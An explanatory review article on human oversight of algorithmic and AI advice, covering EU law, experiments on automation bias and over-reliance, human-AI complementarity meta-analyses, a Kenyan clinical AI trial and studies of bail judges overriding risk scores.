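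In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, describes an old dilemma for judges, teachers, social workers and others who apply public policy to individuals. They have to treat everyone alike by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances. Policies often have vague or conflicting goals, and discretion lets an official balance them for the case at hand. This is a better argument for a human decision than the argument from hidden facts, because more data would not remove the need for discretion.

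But the advice can change how people weigh those aims. Green and Yiling Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others made decisions about government loans. The system scored only risk, and participants then gave risk more weight. In the release task, the score made them respond more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The participants were not judges or loan officials, who may have firmer views about what their decisions are for.

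Discretion also lets people pursue aims that nobody should, such as favouring applicants of their own race. Kahneman and Klein say that replacing loan officers with algorithms made decisions about personal loans fairer, as well as faster and cheaper. An authority can also write down how it wants to trade one aim against another and build that into the system, where the public can inspect it and complain. The case for discretion is stronger where people cannot agree on such a trade-off in advance, or would find any fixed one unjust in some cases.

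### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient harmed by a prescription may want an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that it will not happen again. Software cannot be ashamed or lose its licence, but an organisation can be held responsible for its software's decisions without having a person make each one. A car maker answers for faulty brakes even though nobody there approves each stop. A hospital could likewise answer for what its software prescribes, and it is better placed than one doctor to pay compensation or replace the system.

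There are still good reasons to leave the decision with a particular person. Someone who has to explain a decision to the patient may look harder at it beforehand, and the patient can tell that person something the record does not contain. Both reasons depend on the person having the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. In the invented case, blaming the doctor for not asking about other medicines seems fair if she had 20 minutes with the patient, but much less fair if the practice gave her 30 seconds to sign each prescription.

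The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that second position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Blame can also distort decisions. If a doctor expects more trouble for a harmful override than for a harmful prescription that the software proposed, following the software is safer for her even when she suspects it is wrong.

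### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, stay aware of automation bias, understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. These duties mostly concern design. The provider must build some of the oversight measures into the system, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not require anyone to measure whether overseers' overrides improve decisions.

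No high-risk system has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026, delayed them shortly before that. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- *2 December 2027* for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
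- *2 August 2028* for systems embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

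Because of the word "solely", a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. European data protection authorities have therefore said that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. But counting overrides makes it hard to tell a token reviewer from a good one. Someone who approves 99% of a very accurate system's suggestions may be approving them without looking, or may be examining every case and correctly finding little to change.

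### Green's criticism and the replies

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment in American criminal justice and child welfare. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human review. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green found that in the great majority of the research, people could not do this reliably.

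He also argues that the policies can do harm even when everyone obeys them. An agency can defend a faulty or unjust tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can blame that human when something goes wrong. In one of his examples, a wrongful arrest in Detroit followed a false match by facial-recognition software, and officials blamed the investigators.

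One reply is that the evidence comes from oversight as organisations have practised it, often with poor tools and little training. Green himself leaves open whether oversight can improve, and he mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who screened reports of child abuse and neglect were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. This shows that professionals can sometimes catch a system's errors, though not that they will in most workplaces.

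Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it does not simply take human ability for granted, since it names automation bias and puts duties on the provider before any overseer starts work. This answers only part of the objection, because the doctor would not have learned about the methotrexate from either measure. The right under Article 22 to speak to a person and contest a refusal can be worth having even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software, because the applicant can supply a missing fact and hear a reason.

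Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. If a tool violates basic rights or is too unreliable, the agency should not use it, with or without a person in the loop. Green does not want governments to drop human oversight and leave everything to the machine, but his proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the person using the tool. Individual cases would still need judgement, since no review of a prescribing tool could reveal what one patient is taking. An agency that wanted to rely on its staff for that judgement would have to test whether they can provide it.

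## How do people handle right and wrong advice in experiments?

Psychologists have tested how people respond to advice from machines for more than a decade, and their early results seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found *algorithm aversion*, in which people became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, including some bad ones, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both papers used simple numerical forecasts and appeared before chatbots became common.

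### From a good first impression to doubt

Both findings can be true because the two sets of experiments put people in different positions. In the 2015 experiments, many participants first saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own. In the 2019 experiments, people typically made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could move their estimate as far towards it as they liked. They did not learn how accurate the advice was. People may start with a good opinion of an algorithm and turn against it after seeing it fail, especially if they must either accept everything it says or drop it.

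Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tracked such a change over five conversations. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of these with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The student learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the advisor always argued against the student's own answer.

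On the fifth question, students switched to the always-right advisor's answer 95% of the time and to the half-right advisor's 80% of the time. They switched to the always-wrong advisor's answer 61% of the time, although they had just seen it make four mistakes in a row. With only two options, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can pick the other answer. The students were very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But some were clearly still following the always-wrong advisor, even though they rated it as often wrong.

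Students could not judge the arguments themselves. On the fifth question, the advisor persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the false one, a difference that could easily be chance. They learned from the feedback. Across the series of experiments, people with feedback followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. People without feedback followed helpful advisors 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time, so a good track record gave an advisor no advantage. People usually relied heavily on advice at first and less after they saw errors, which fits both of the early findings.

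### Are people and systems better together?

A person who follows some wrong advice may still do better with a system than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, systems alone, and the two together. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with a system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The experiments therefore did not find *complementarity* on average, which means that a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

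The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Together, compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| System better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

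The result for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although it is reliably better than the result for choosing between options. The difference is much larger when experiments are split by whether people or the system did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and a system that was 73% accurate in each task. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, so they would have done better to accept all of its suggestions. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system, which was better than either people or the system alone.

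Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust advice about it. If they are right, complementarity on a task will become rarer as systems overtake people at it, unless the two divide the work differently. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the system separate parts of the task, too few to show whether this works better.

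The comparison is also demanding, because the combination has to beat the better of the person and the system, and people may not know in advance which that is. When the two are about equal, chance decides which one looks better and raises the score to beat. This probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, but it could hardly explain a loss of half a standard deviation where the system was better.

These studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of them used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of improvement, but a later synthesis by the same team suggests otherwise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse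 than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval overlaps the earlier one, so the loss persists but has not clearly grown.

The newer figure warrants caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. AI agents found the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The synthesis found better results where people and AI had divided the work, but those experiments may differ in other ways too.

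The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. People and AI together performed somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 also needed feedback to tell a good advisor from a bad one.

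### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, participants answered seven such questions. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had programmed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, each with a short explanation.

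People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These rates leave out everyone who chose not to ask, and some people who "followed" wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. The fairer comparison is with the group that had no chatbot, which got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is about 14 percentage points lower than the group without it.

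Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Two further experiments changed the conditions. One gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The other paid some participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. The rates give approximately these values of d′ and the criterion, which is lower the readier people are to follow advice:

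| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

People given only 30 seconds could not tell right advice from wrong, although the difference between them and the group without a time limit may be due to chance. Pay and feedback had a much clearer effect, making people better at telling right advice from wrong. The richest display in the used-car experiment, by contrast, had mainly made people more willing to agree with the advice.

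Participants with pay and feedback probably put their extra effort into solving the questions. On a question without the chatbot, they scored 64.2%, against 42.4% for the others, and someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can easily reject an answer of 10. The same people received both pay and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Even these participants scored only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, well below their score without it.

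People were also more confident with the chatbot. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

A person who doubts both the advice and their own answer can sometimes decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share fell from 35% to 1%.

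With no money at stake, people with AI advice got 9.2% of the questions right and people without it got 27.5%, so the advice must have led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right. Only the third of the five experiments measured confidence, which was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, participants were reminded of these terms before every question. Those with AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong. At those rates they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. The incentive made people ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still did far worse than people who had no AI.

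Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, which is that people may have kept the same threshold and believed the AI. Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile when one is more than 50% sure, and people with AI advice were on average far above that. Their belief had some basis, since several leading models often got these questions right, apart from the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" responses to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

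### Is AI the problem, or wrong advice?

Wrong advice can mislead even doctors, who have more at stake than people answering film questions and more knowledge with which to catch errors. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed written cases with suggestions from a language model. Diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% among those who received some suggestions with planted errors and 84.9% among those whose suggestions had none, so training evidently did not fully protect them. Because the trial compared worse advice with better advice, it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

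Zwaan and colleagues replied that wrong information harms reasoning regardless of its source. A doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a colleague may also stop looking for the right one. If so, the trial measured a general weakness in how people use advice, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for it.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians the same advice but varied its stated source. Of the physicians, 138 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each saw eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

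Both groups of physicians made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong, and the label giving its source made no detectable difference to their accuracy. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, though the label may still have a small effect. Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. People's stated opinions of AI are therefore a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

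Individuals responded very differently to wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received it, and about the same share were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Expertise helped, but many radiologists still followed wrong advice. Like the Qazi trial, the experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot separate the harm done by wrong advice from the help given by right advice.

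*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which a total of 223 people who said they were doctors each treated 60 invented patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. The doctors could have discovered this because they saw, after each decision, whether the patient had recovered.

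In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for everyone. Doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of those labelled less sensitive. If they had treated the second group as often as the first, about five more of its 30 patients would have recovered. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second. On a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective), they rated its effectiveness at about 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. The correct rating was 0 for both.

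Following the labels also made them harder to check. In the first experiment, a typical doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug. The second experiment offered a better comparison, since a typical doctor left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. Some doctors may have misread the effectiveness scale and reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments. This could explain why they rated a useless drug so highly, but not why they rated it differently for the two groups.

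The doctors knew only the patients' labels and outcomes, and they had no reason to think the AI was experimental, so Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to hospitals. They had found the same pattern earlier among members of the public, in experiments that did not explicitly describe the classification as an AI's work. That is more evidence that a wrong label misleads people even when no machine is involved.

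AI advice can still differ from human advice in more than its label. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and the model may have argued better. The objection from Zwaan and colleagues is therefore right about the label, but it does not show that AI and human advice are equally risky. A system that can argue fluently for any answer may mislead more people than a colleague with the same wrong idea.

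### What planted errors can show

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice by planting errors. In ordinary use, people may get more wrong advice on harder questions, so it is difficult to tell whether the advice or the question caused a mistake. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by choosing at random which advice was wrong, so that right and wrong advice came with equally hard questions on average. Planting errors also lets researchers collect hundreds of responses to wrong advice in a day, which would take years with a system that seldom errs.

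But an experiment cannot show how often a system will harm people if the researchers chose how often it was wrong. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, it raised scores by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a chatbot with a different error rate, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%, which is well above the 46% they managed alone but still far below the chatbot's 95%. The two meta-analyses found the same pattern.

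Following advice this readily looks careless in such an experiment, but it might be sensible outside it. Someone who has used a reliable chatbot for a year has good reason to expect right answers, and nobody told the participants that the chatbot in the experiment would be wrong half the time. If a system were 95% accurate, a person who followed 92.7% of its right advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice would lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones, assuming both errors did equal harm. People would probably adjust to a different error rate if they found out about it, but the students who talked to GPT-4.5 adjusted only when someone told them the right answers.

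Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. The wrong answers about the bat and ball were the ones people already tended to give, and researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could. A real system's mistakes might be obviously wrong, or more convincing than any a researcher would invent.

Most of these experiments also measure whether people recognise correct advice rather than advice that fits their situation, because questions like the bat-and-ball problem have the same answer for everyone. Someone who does badly on such questions might still notice immediately that a suggested flight leaves before her children finish school.

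## What happens when professionals can override advice at work?

Professionals often know more about a case than participants in an experiment do, and they can usually ask a question or order a test before deciding. They also have less time for each case and may have to answer for the result. Field studies show how they use advice under these conditions. Unlike experimenters, researchers in the field don't plant errors in the advice, so they need another way to decide which overrides were right. Some ask a panel of experts, while others look at arrests, profits or how long a new employee stayed. Each of these measures can miss something the professional knew.

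### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' health. The trial took place in 16 private clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. The researchers enrolled 103 of these officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomly gave 52 officers a tool called AI Consult, while the other 51 used the same electronic record without it.

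AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the officer typed. A green light meant it had found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The officers could accept, change or ignore its advice. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which it worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful even without a diagnosis because it gave her a reason to examine his heart, which she could do straight away.

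The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It happened to 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are a little misleading because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told reporters that it would take about 139,000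 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. However, officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly), 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. The officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Of the 232 alerts they ignored, at least 150 were ones the panel rated safe and appropriate, because it rated only 82 neutral or worse. If "safe and appropriate" meant "right", an officer would have needed a sign of error about 11 times as common with wrong alerts as with right ones for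 an override to be more likely right than wrong.

The panel judged only 28.4% of the officers' decisions justified. That figure covers decisions to follow the advice as well as overrides. The panel faulted 716 of the 1,000 decisions, and only 232 were refusals, so it must have faulted at least 484 decisions to follow an alert fully or partly. It probably objected mainly to partial following. If it approved of every decision to follow an alert fully, it approved of only 89 of the other 805, or 11%.

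The panel's members were not in the consulting room, so they could not see the patient or hear anything that the officer left out of the notes. An officer may have skipped a recommended test because the patient could not pay for it, for example, without typing the reason. The article does not set out what the panel read when it judged the alerts. If it worked from the record, it had the same blind spot as the tool, which saw only what the officer typed. The two could then agree that a piece of advice was sound when the officer had good reason to reject it. (The panel also didn't know which officers had the tool when it classified treatment failures, but that made its judgement fairer.)

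Unrecorded facts are unlikely to explain most of the 716 decisions. But advice can also be safe and appropriate without being much use. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and says the others are seldom wrong. Her team may see five or six patients an hour, so an officer might reasonably skip sound advice that would change nothing for the patient. The trial cannot show whether patients would have done better if officers had followed every alert, because it did not require any officer to do so.

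### How officers came to use the alerts

Penda had tried the same tool earlier in 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half of the officers had the tool. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool read the records of 5,666 visits. In visits from March onward, after a month for settling in, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so the later trial is more independent evidence.

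The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Either the physicians were strict or most of these errors did no harm that showed within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, gives a reason to expect the second explanation. Many primary care patients have common conditions that get better by themselves, so even much better decisions may have little effect on outcomes.

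Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert still in place, which it called "left in red". For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference. Some officers got the alerts too late because the software was slow. Others wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when it was awkward to change the plan.

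Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached officers to type during the visit, and colleagues who used the tool well gave them weekly feedback. Officers also learned how their own "left in red" rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% for officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% for those without it. The share that *started* in red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers had learned to avoid whatever set off the alerts. They may have been treating patients better, or just writing notes that set off fewer alerts.

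Following more alerts is only an improvement if the alerts are right. By the end of the rollout, some officers left no visits in red, but an officer who followed every alert, including the mistaken ones, would have the same result. Korom and colleagues checked the alerts against the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in a part of the visit, grouped by the last light the tool showed for that part.

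| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A red light on treatment was a useful warning, since errors were twice as common as with a green light. Yet the physicians found no serious error in about a third of the visits with a red light on treatment. A red light on tests was not a useful warning, although few visits ended with one and the estimate is imprecise. Officers therefore had good reason to treat alerts about tests differently from alerts about treatment, but they got no credit for this under a single "left in red" score. The physicians' judgements were not very reliable either. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

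The trial began four days after this rollout ended. Some officers in the trial's comparison group had probably used the tool before and may have kept habits they learned from it, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

### Bail judges

Court records provide a more objective measure than expert opinion, because they show whether a defendant returned to court and whether the police arrested that person again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses such records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there receive a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant before trial. The law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, which the researchers define as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

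A judge may override the algorithm just because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 commit misconduct. If the algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores, and 14 of them would have committed misconduct, the judge's choices led to two more cases than the algorithm's would have.

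The figure of 14 is hard to estimate because the judge detained some of the 80 people, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could use outcomes under the more lenient judges to estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Several ways of making this estimate gave similar results, as did separate analyses of missed court dates, new arrests and new violent crimes.

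On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

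The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data. To find out what else the judges were using, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the data the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they must have used helpful information that was not in those data. The other judges did worse than their model, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

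In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. This is close to Meehl's fear that a vivid fact would seem decisive but have little bearing on the case.

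The better judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment as a condition of release. Some of their advantage may therefore come from reducing misconduct rather than predicting it better. Ordering these conditions would still be a good use of discretion, because an algorithm that only recommends release or detention would not suggest them.

Greater scrutiny did not improve the judges' choices. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation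 raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the risk a judge takes in making a decision, since a judge who releases someone on the system's advice may expect less blame if it goes badly.

### Managers, merchants and social workers

Employers can judge an override by what happened to the person they hired. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who received job test results and could hire against the test's recommendation. Managers who did so more often ended up with employees who left sooner. The study compares managers, so it cannot show which individual overrides were mistakes. It also doesn't measure what made employees valuable apart from how long they stayed.

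Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a tool that recommended which products to stock. The overrides lowered profits on average but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for newer products, while merchants could learn about demand from other sources.

Green's exception, the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County who tended to resist faulty risk scores, comes from a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. The screeners had also heard the caller's account, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. Because the study judged their decisions against the score the software should have shown, it is good evidence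 that they noticed faulty scores but weaker evidence that they made the right decision about each child.

Doctors routinely override hospital software's warnings about drug allergies, interactions and doses. Researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by asking other clinicians to read the chart afterwards. A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't necessarily mean that doctors can tell which warnings matter. If 90 of 100 warnings do not matter for the patient, a doctor who dismisses all 100 unread will be right 90 times but miss all 10 that matter.

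Frequent warnings can make this kind of dismissal more likely. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2017 in which large numbers of recommendations wore clinicians out and made them accept fewer. In the paper's own online experiment on personal finance, people who considered themselves experts also accepted less advice over time, although all of it was appropriate. Penda's designers met the same problem while testing AI Consult, which raised red alerts whenever a patient's history lacked details that the clinics did not normally record. The designers had to relax the rule.

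Angelova and colleagues mention two studies of doctors who depart from written guidelines about medicines, and the two point in different directions. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) looked at atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people. Doctors and their relatives may be using their greater knowledge, though a doctor can also be too confident about her own family's health.

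### When a banker has the final say

Giving a person the final say can also change how customers respond to advice. In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice over which a banker had the final say. According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse. Customers followed it more closely when a banker was involved, because they felt more comfortable with the decision.

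Human involvement had better results here than with most of the judges, although the bankers' contribution was partly reassurance. Reassurance is valuable if it gets people to act on sound advice they would otherwise have ignored. But customers would presumably feel just as reassured if the banker had approved the advice without reading it, and they would then be more likely to follow bad advice too.

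### Reviewing code that AI wrote

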